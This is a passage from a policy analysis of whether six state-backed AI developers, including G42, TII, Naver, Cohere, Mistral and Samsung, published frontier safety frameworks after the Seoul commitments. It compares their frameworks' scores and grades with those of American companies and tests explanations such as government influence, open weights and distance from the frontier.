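Adding the Chinese companies to the comparison nearly closes the gap in publication. Nine of the fourteen American and Chinese signatories (64%) published, compared with three of the six (50%, p = 0.64). It is therefore fair to describe the six as behind the American companies, but they are barely behind the other signatories as a whole.

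### The quality of the twelve frameworks

The SaferAI scores compare what the companies wrote.

| Company | Home country | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | United States | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | UAE | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
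| Meta | United States | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | United States | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | United States | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | United States | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | United States | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | United States | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
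| Naver | South Korea | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

G42, Naver and Cohere average 14%, and the nine American companies average about 21%. There are 220 ways to pick three frameworks from the twelve, and 26 of them average 14% or lower. Three frameworks picked at random would therefore average this low about 12% of the time, or 24% if equally large gaps in the other direction also count.

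SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which may have biased G42's score upward. Without that score, the group's average falls to 9%, based on Naver and Cohere alone. This is less than half the American average, and it leaves no evidence that a company outside the United States can write a framework near the top of the range. But excluding G42 entirely overcorrects for a possible bias. G42's score would have to be very wrong to change the basic picture of one fairly complete framework and two thin ones.

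The three companies nearly match the American companies on governance, averaging 21% compared with 23%, although this also depends on G42. On risk identification and on risk analysis, the American average is nearly twice as high.

Much of the difference in overall scores comes from a few leading developers. Stelling and colleagues class Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the "frontier five" because of their models' capabilities, and these five average 25%. The other four American publishers (Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic) average 16%, only two points more than G42, Naver and Cohere. All of the frontier five published, compared with four of the other six American signatories and three of the six companies examined here. The six look fairly similar to the American companies that were also behind the leaders.

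On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is outside the frontier five. Nvidia, for instance, promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frontier five could learn from such practices. They also suggest that a company whose models are not yet dangerous can make ambitious commitments more easily, because it is under less pressure to carry them out. That caution applies to G42, whose framework promises annual audits.

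### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project graded the original sixteen signatories on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. The highest grade was a B-, which Anthropic received, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project judged that ten of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

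METR's index lists frameworks from ten of the same sixteen companies, but the Midas Project found that only six had fully kept the promise. At least four companies therefore published something that the Midas Project considered incomplete.

This is its main disagreement with SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues treat Meta and xAI as having fulfilled their promise to publish, and they rank Meta's framework fourth of the twelve. The two groups differ partly because they asked different questions. A framework can compare well with its rivals and still omit something the company promised at Seoul, such as an account of how outsiders check compliance. They also differ because of timing, at least for xAI, which had only a draft in February 2025. SaferAI scored the version xAI released that August.

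The Midas Project graded companies against a promise they had made, whereas SaferAI's criteria go beyond that promise, so Anthropic's B- from the first and 34% from the second conflict less than they appear to. Both rank Anthropic first and criticize vague thresholds, and this agreement is more useful than either score.

### Industry membership and an earlier promise

AI companies had made voluntary promises to a government before the Seoul commitments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight, on topics such as red-teaming, protection of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well sixteen companies had kept them. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every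 question separately and agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. Each scored at least 66%, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, also did better than those that joined that September (69% against 45%). This is almost the same finding as the one about Forum members, because every first-round company except Inflection was a Forum member by the end of 2024. Inflection scored 37%, below the figure for the September group.

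Forum membership also predicts the Seoul results. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.04, much lower than for the comparison between the six state-backed firms and the American ones. The members' frameworks average 24% on SaferAI's scale, and the other six average 14%. The Forum publishes guidance on writing and carrying out frameworks, but these differences don't prove that it improves anyone's conduct. Its members are also large American companies with the staff to do the work, and companies already inclined to make such promises may be the most likely to join.

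Cohere is the only one of the six state-backed companies in the White House study. It scored 43% on the earlier promises, slightly above the average for non-members but below IBM's 53%. IBM then failed to publish a framework for severe risks, so a good record on general responsible practice evidently does not ensure that a company will write down when it would stop developing or deploying a model.

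Wang and colleagues gave Cohere and ten other companies 0% for protecting model weights because they found no public evidence of it. About six weeks after their cut-off date, Cohere published its Seoul framework, which describes limits on access to unreleased weights. Cohere may have had those controls all along. If so, promising to publish a document by a fixed date led it to disclose information that it had not disclosed under a general promise to protect the weights. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies publish a transparency report six months after making a commitment.

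### Changes to the American frameworks

Several American companies have changed their documents since they were scored, so the scores are a poor fixed standard for judging the six firms. Stelling and colleagues tracked two rewrites in detail, including xAI's. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside testers examine its safeguards. By August, the company said only that it "may" give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds.

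Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise. Its earlier framework set a threshold for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The newer version refers only to "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it, and it no longer names the internal councils that review such decisions.

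In version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Unlike the other two companies, it explained its reasons at length. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score in the table, is for version 2.2, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has since reached version 3.4, so version 2.2 is no longer in force. Naver's 10% is also for a text that is no longer in force.

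The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the newer American frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as fuller but with "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. Naver's rewrite fits that description fairly well, with better governance but fewer firm rules. Naver also dropped its quarterly review without saying why, much as xAI and Google DeepMind had done before it.

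A California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It took effect in January 2026, a month after METR's count, so later counts will partly measure compliance with a law that does not apply to most of the six firms.

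## Whether state backing explains the differences

State backing alone does not explain which of the six companies published a safety framework. The UAE and South Korea each have two signatories, and in each country only one published a framework for severe risks. A government could still have influenced what its company did. It could press the company to keep a promise made at a diplomatic summit, or protect it from outside pressure to do so. It could receive safety information privately, so outsiders could infer little from the company's public silence. It could also help set the thresholds for its own project as an owner or customer.

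### Pressure to keep the promise

If governments had pressed their companies, there might be signs of it, such as a minister publicly asking for a missing framework, a funding agreement that required one, or a statement at a later summit about the companies that had not delivered.

G42 comes closest to fitting this account. It presented its framework at the Paris summit, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). On the day G42 published the framework, the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad carried a report on it from the state news agency, WAM. The Emirati state was evidently willing to publicise it, but this does not show that any official had asked for it. If officials wanted the publicity, it is odd that they did not get a framework from TII as well, since they control TII outright.

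The governments' joint follow-up at Paris was mild. France, Canada, South Korea and the UAE signed the closing declaration, which commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. It did not mention the deadline that had expired that week or name any company.

At Seoul, governments aimed to set shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, so the governments were in a weak position to criticize companies that had none either.

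The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after the deadline. The summits' labels had changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, which suggests that safety promises had become a smaller part of the agenda. It is unclear whether any official raised the missing frameworks there, publicly or privately.

Campaigners did ask governments to act. When The Midas Project graded the companies in February 2025, its press release quoted Jimmy Pham as saying that governments and civil society had "a critical role" in preventing companies from profiting from the reputation they gained by making safety promises they failed to keep.

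### Protection from pressure

A government that wanted to protect its company might defend the company's silence, resist rules that would force it to publish, or keep giving it money and contracts even if it didn't publish. France argued for lighter European rules, but that was before Mistral signed the Seoul commitments.

Governments' actions after the deadline are more relevant. The French armed forces ministry signed its agreement with Mistral eleven months after the company missed the deadline to publish a safety framework. Canada agreed to buy a stake in Cohere, whose framework had scored lowest of the twelve. These decisions suggest that a missing or weak framework did the companies little harm at home.

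A company with a loyal government customer may also have less to fear from a bad grade in a public assessment. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to such assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

A government contract is weak evidence that a state is deliberately protecting an AI company, because governments buy AI for many reasons. The Seoul text also has no penalty, so there was little to protect companies from. That changed for Mistral when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. French pressure on the Commission to treat Mistral leniently would be much better evidence of protection than a contract.

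### Safety information shared in private

A company that publishes nothing may still share a lot with its government. Evidence would include an agreement with a national AI safety institute, an evaluation by one, or an official's confirmation that the government had received test results. The table lists the known examples.

| Company | Known dealings | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Agreed in 2025 to work with the Canadian and British institutes | Whether either has evaluated a model for severe risks |
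| Mistral | Gave state authorities a less restricted Large 4 before releasing its weights | Which authorities, and what they found |
| Naver | Names South Korea's AI Safety Institute as a collaborator | Which models or tests the work covers |
| G42 | Has a council that reports to shareholders "as required" | Whether Mubadala has received test results |
| TII | Belongs to a government body | Whether that body sees any safety tests |
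| Samsung | None confirmed | Whether it shares results with the institute |

Naver's entry comes from its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which also lists South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. Collaboration with a safety institute could range from a full evaluation of HyperCLOVA X to joint work on a standard.

According to G42's October 2025 report, the Responsible AI Executive Council is the company's highest body for such matters and reports to the board and, when required, to shareholders. Mubadala is a shareholder, so the Abu Dhabi government has a formal route to information about how G42 manages AI risk. But it would receive that information as an investor, and an investor may want models released quickly. G42 described the council at the time as "ready to actively engage", so the council may not have reported anything yet.

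The October 2025 report also appears to be the annual transparency report that G42 promised in its framework. Seven months later, the framework's web page did not link to it, so someone who checked only that page could have thought G42 had not kept its promise.

Wang and colleagues point out that companies may lack the authority to disclose information they have shared with governments, so secrecy is not always their choice. TII could in principle have tested a Falcon model for weapons-related abilities, reported the results to its owner and been told not to disclose them.

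Even so, private disclosure would not fulfil the promise, because the Seoul text, as reproduced by AGORA, includes it in addition to a published framework. TII could say, without revealing any test results, that its parent council reviews every Falcon model before release.

Governments also differ in their technical institutions. South Korea, France and Canada were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes that first met in November 2024, but the UAE was not. A Korean or Canadian company therefore has a more obvious place to send a model for testing than an Emirati company does.

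### Government influence over thresholds

There is little sign that governments helped set state-backed companies' risk thresholds, either by advising on their frameworks or by writing safety limits into funding agreements. G42 scored 0% in the SaferAI study for seeking guidance from regulators on how much risk to accept. G42 says it follows the UAE's AI strategy and policy guidance, but a national strategy would not set a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon. The known conditions on Canada's investment in Cohere do not include a safety limit, though the confidential terms could.

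Among these documents, official influence is clearest in Naver's 2026 rewrite, which takes its definition of a high-risk service from the AI Basic Act. But the Act applies to every company in South Korea, so Naver would have had the same reason to use that definition even if it had never received state support.

### Models for the armed forces and security services

A government has the most say over a model when it buys the model for its own armed forces or intelligence services. No published framework among the six is known to have a rule for such models. Naver's current framework does not mention defence, and neither does the online summary of G42's. The examples in Cohere's framework are mostly office tasks, although the company does intelligence and military work.

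G42 has a committee that must approve "sensitive, Frontier or high-risk applications" before deployment. A system for the Emirati armed forces would presumably need its approval. It is unclear whether the committee has ever reviewed such a system, or whether it could refuse a project wanted by the UAE's national security adviser, who is also G42's chairman.

Defence brought in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue in May 2026, with contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Its smaller models could go into drones and other weapons. Mistral has taken the clearest public position on who should decide how its models are used. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Arthur Mensch said. He argued that the defence ministry had far more legitimacy to make them, and that Mistral's responsibility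 was to choose its customers.

He has a reasonable point about who should decide how an army fights. But the Seoul commitments deal mainly with questions such as what a model can do and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they have no exemption for military models. Suppose the French armed forces asked for a version of Large 4 fine-tuned on classified methods of attack. The soldiers might be entitled to use it, but a thief who copied the weights from a headquarters server would have the same tool. Mistral knows the model best, so the company would still need to test it and decide how well the customer must protect it.

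Mistral could publish a threshold for such models without revealing anything about military operations, and the commitments let it withhold test results if publishing them would increase risk. The law is unlikely to require a threshold, because the EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exclusion.

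### Two companies from the same country

G42 and TII have the same home government and close ties to the rulers of Abu Dhabi, but G42 published and TII did not. Being Emirati is therefore not enough to make a company publish or to prevent it from publishing. The same reasoning applies to Naver and Samsung, at least for their original documents.

This comparison rules out only the simplest theory, that the home country alone determines whether a company publishes. Suppose strong encouragement from the home government gives each company a 60% chance of publishing, and without it the chance is 30%. Exactly one of two companies would then publish 48% of the time with encouragement (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 42% of the time without it (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Because a split result is almost as likely in either case, it is weak evidence about whether the government had some influence.

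The Emirati companies also differ in oversight, since G42 answers to the national security adviser and its shareholders, while TII answers to a government research council. Officials in one part of the state may have cared about the Seoul promise when those in another did not.

Korea's National Pension Service owns shares in both Naver and Samsung, so its stake cannot by itself explain why Naver wrote about loss of human control and Samsung did not. Naver's place in the national AI project cannot explain the difference either, because the science ministry chose Naver's team more than a year after Naver had published on the subject.

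The Korean comparison also depends on how one classifies Samsung's device policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken their promise. Since METR lists only six companies that published nothing, the eight presumably include Samsung and IBM. Under METR's (2025) more lenient classification, both Korean companies published something, and they differ in what they published.

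Even that difference has shrunk, because Naver's 2026 rewrite looks more like Samsung's policy. Both companies sell to millions of ordinary users, which may have shaped their documents more than government officials did.

### The kind of tie

Sorting the companies by type of state backing does not help explain the differences. Of the two under state ownership or control, G42 published and TII did not. Of the two with public investment or funding, Cohere published and Mistral did not. The two Korean companies, which have the pension fund as a minority shareholder, also split.

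The degree of state control does not explain the differences any better. The state has the most power over TII, which published nothing, and probably the least over Samsung, which published only a device policy. The three companies that published frameworks fall in between. Concluding that moderate state involvement works best would mean fitting a theory to just six companies.

### The frontier definition

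A rival explanation is that some companies did not publish because their models were too far behind the leaders. They could cite the Seoul definition of frontier AI to justify this. This loophole could explain why TII did not publish and, less directly, why Samsung wrote about phones.

It does not explain G42, Naver and Cohere, which were also behind the leaders but published anyway. It also does not fit Mistral, which cannot easily advertise its models as frontier AI and then rely on the loophole. Mistral describes itself as "born to put frontier AI in everyone's hands", and in May 2026 it said it was working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all domains.

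The White House had already tried to address this problem. Its first voluntary commitments, in July 2023, covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Eight more companies joined that September, including Cohere, and many of them were well behind the leaders. As Wang and colleagues describe, the White House then changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Under that test, a new Falcon model from TII would be covered if it was more powerful than every earlier Falcon model, even if it trailed OpenAI's models. A company that released only small models might still avoid coverage if it had once built a much larger one.

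Eight months later, the Seoul commitments went back to comparing companies with the whole industry, probably because a company's best model may be harmless and governments were most worried about the most capable ones. This left weaker developers without a clear duty.

A fixed date would avoid both problems. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leaders, has the developer set limits below the level of the best models of early 2024 and run inexpensive tests for dangerous abilities. One test, ProtocolQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4%. The developer chooses its own limit well below both scores.

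If TII set its limit at 45%, a Falcon model that scored 30% would pass, and TII would publish the score with the release. A model that scored 50% would require fuller testing and, if necessary, stronger safeguards. So would a model specially trained on biological data, whatever its score. The limit would not rise as the leading models improved, so a model that scored 50% would still require fuller testing even if the leaders were scoring 90%.

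METR leaves the limits blank for the company to fill in, and the tests are inexpensive, so being far from the frontier is a poor reason for a company not to write a framework, though it does justify keeping the framework short.

### Open weights, resources and outside demands

Open weights could explain why TII and Mistral published no framework. Both built their reputations on releasing models for anyone to download, and a serious framework might require them to stop. They would also struggle to write its section on safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which other researchers reversed by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. It calls the available safeguards for open models immature.

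But they also report evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data holds up better. TII or Mistral could have described how it filters its data and what result would delay a release. G42 and Meta, which have also released open models, both published frameworks. Mensch told AFP that Mistral always deploys models "in environments where we can unplug them". That may be true of its own servers, but Mistral cannot shut down a copy of Large 4 that someone else has downloaded.

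Staff and money explain little about which companies published a framework. Samsung is by far the largest of the six companies and wrote five pages about devices, while the much smaller Cohere wrote a framework. Resources may matter more for the quality of a framework. G42 has been hiring specialists in machine learning, safety, ethics, law and policy, and its framework is the most complete of the three.

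Foreign partners are a good explanation for G42, which needed American chips and had Microsoft as an investor. G42 and Microsoft also set up a research foundation for responsible AI in Abu Dhabi with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. TII had less to gain from the US government. The explanation works less well for Naver, which published its framework two years before NVIDIA agreed to invest in it. Mistral's foreign investors and military customers did not get it to publish a framework, though they may never have asked for one.

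Help from METR and SaferAI probably explains much of the quality of G42's framework. It is a weaker explanation for the decision to publish, because other developers could get help too. METR offers on its website to support those that want to write a framework. The explanation for why G42 wanted one therefore lies with its partners, owners or managers.

The prospect of binding law could explain why Mistral waited. The EU's Code of Practice was still a draft when the Paris deadline passed, and a company might sensibly have delayed writing a framework until it knew what the regulator would require. That reason no longer applied once the Commission published the final Code in July 2025. American companies also expected to fall under the European rules, yet several published on time. Legislation better explains Naver's rewrite, since Naver cites the AI Basic Act as one of its reasons.

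The table lists the companies that each explanation fits and fails.

| Explanation | Fits | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | TII, Samsung | G42, Naver, Cohere, Mistral |
| Open weights | TII, Mistral | Samsung, G42 |
| Staff and money | G42, Naver | Samsung, Mistral, Cohere |
| Foreign partners' demands | G42, perhaps TII | Naver, Mistral |
| Help from outside advisers | G42's quality | The decision to publish or not |
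| Binding law | Mistral's delay, Naver's rewrite | TII, Samsung, Naver's first framework |

A plausible account combines several of these explanations. G42 wanted to reassure American partners and had expert help. TII was behind the leaders, attached to open release and apparently under no pressure from its owner. Mistral was also attached to open release and had a European law to wait for. This account may well be right, but it uses a different explanation for almost every company, so it would fit nearly any set of results.

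### Why six cases cannot settle it

Six companies are too few to prove any single explanation. Three of the six published. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so a factor that applied to three at random would have a 5% chance of matching exactly the three that published and a 5% chance of matching exactly the three that didn't. Even a perfect match would therefore have a two-sided p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

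Considering many explanations makes it more likely that one will match by chance. With six unrelated factors, each applying to three companies, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 47%. None of the six rival explanations in the table is a perfect match.

There is also no unbacked signatory in the UAE, South Korea, France or Canada to compare the six companies with, since all of them have some tie to their home state. Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom cannot serve as the comparison because they signed only the Seoul AI Business Pledge and never promised a framework. The six may not be typical either. If the hosts invited companies that already had good relations with governments, state ties may help explain who signed as well as what they did afterwards.

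A change within one company may be more informative than a comparison between companies. Naver lost its place in the national AI project in January 2026 and issued a framework with fewer firm rules that July. The timing fits the idea that state support had encouraged stricter promises, but Naver made those promises before it had that support, and a new law had taken effect in the meantime. Cohere's ties to the state, by contrast, are growing. It wrote version 1.0 of its framework when the Canadian government was paying for some of its computing, and will write the next version with the government as a shareholder.
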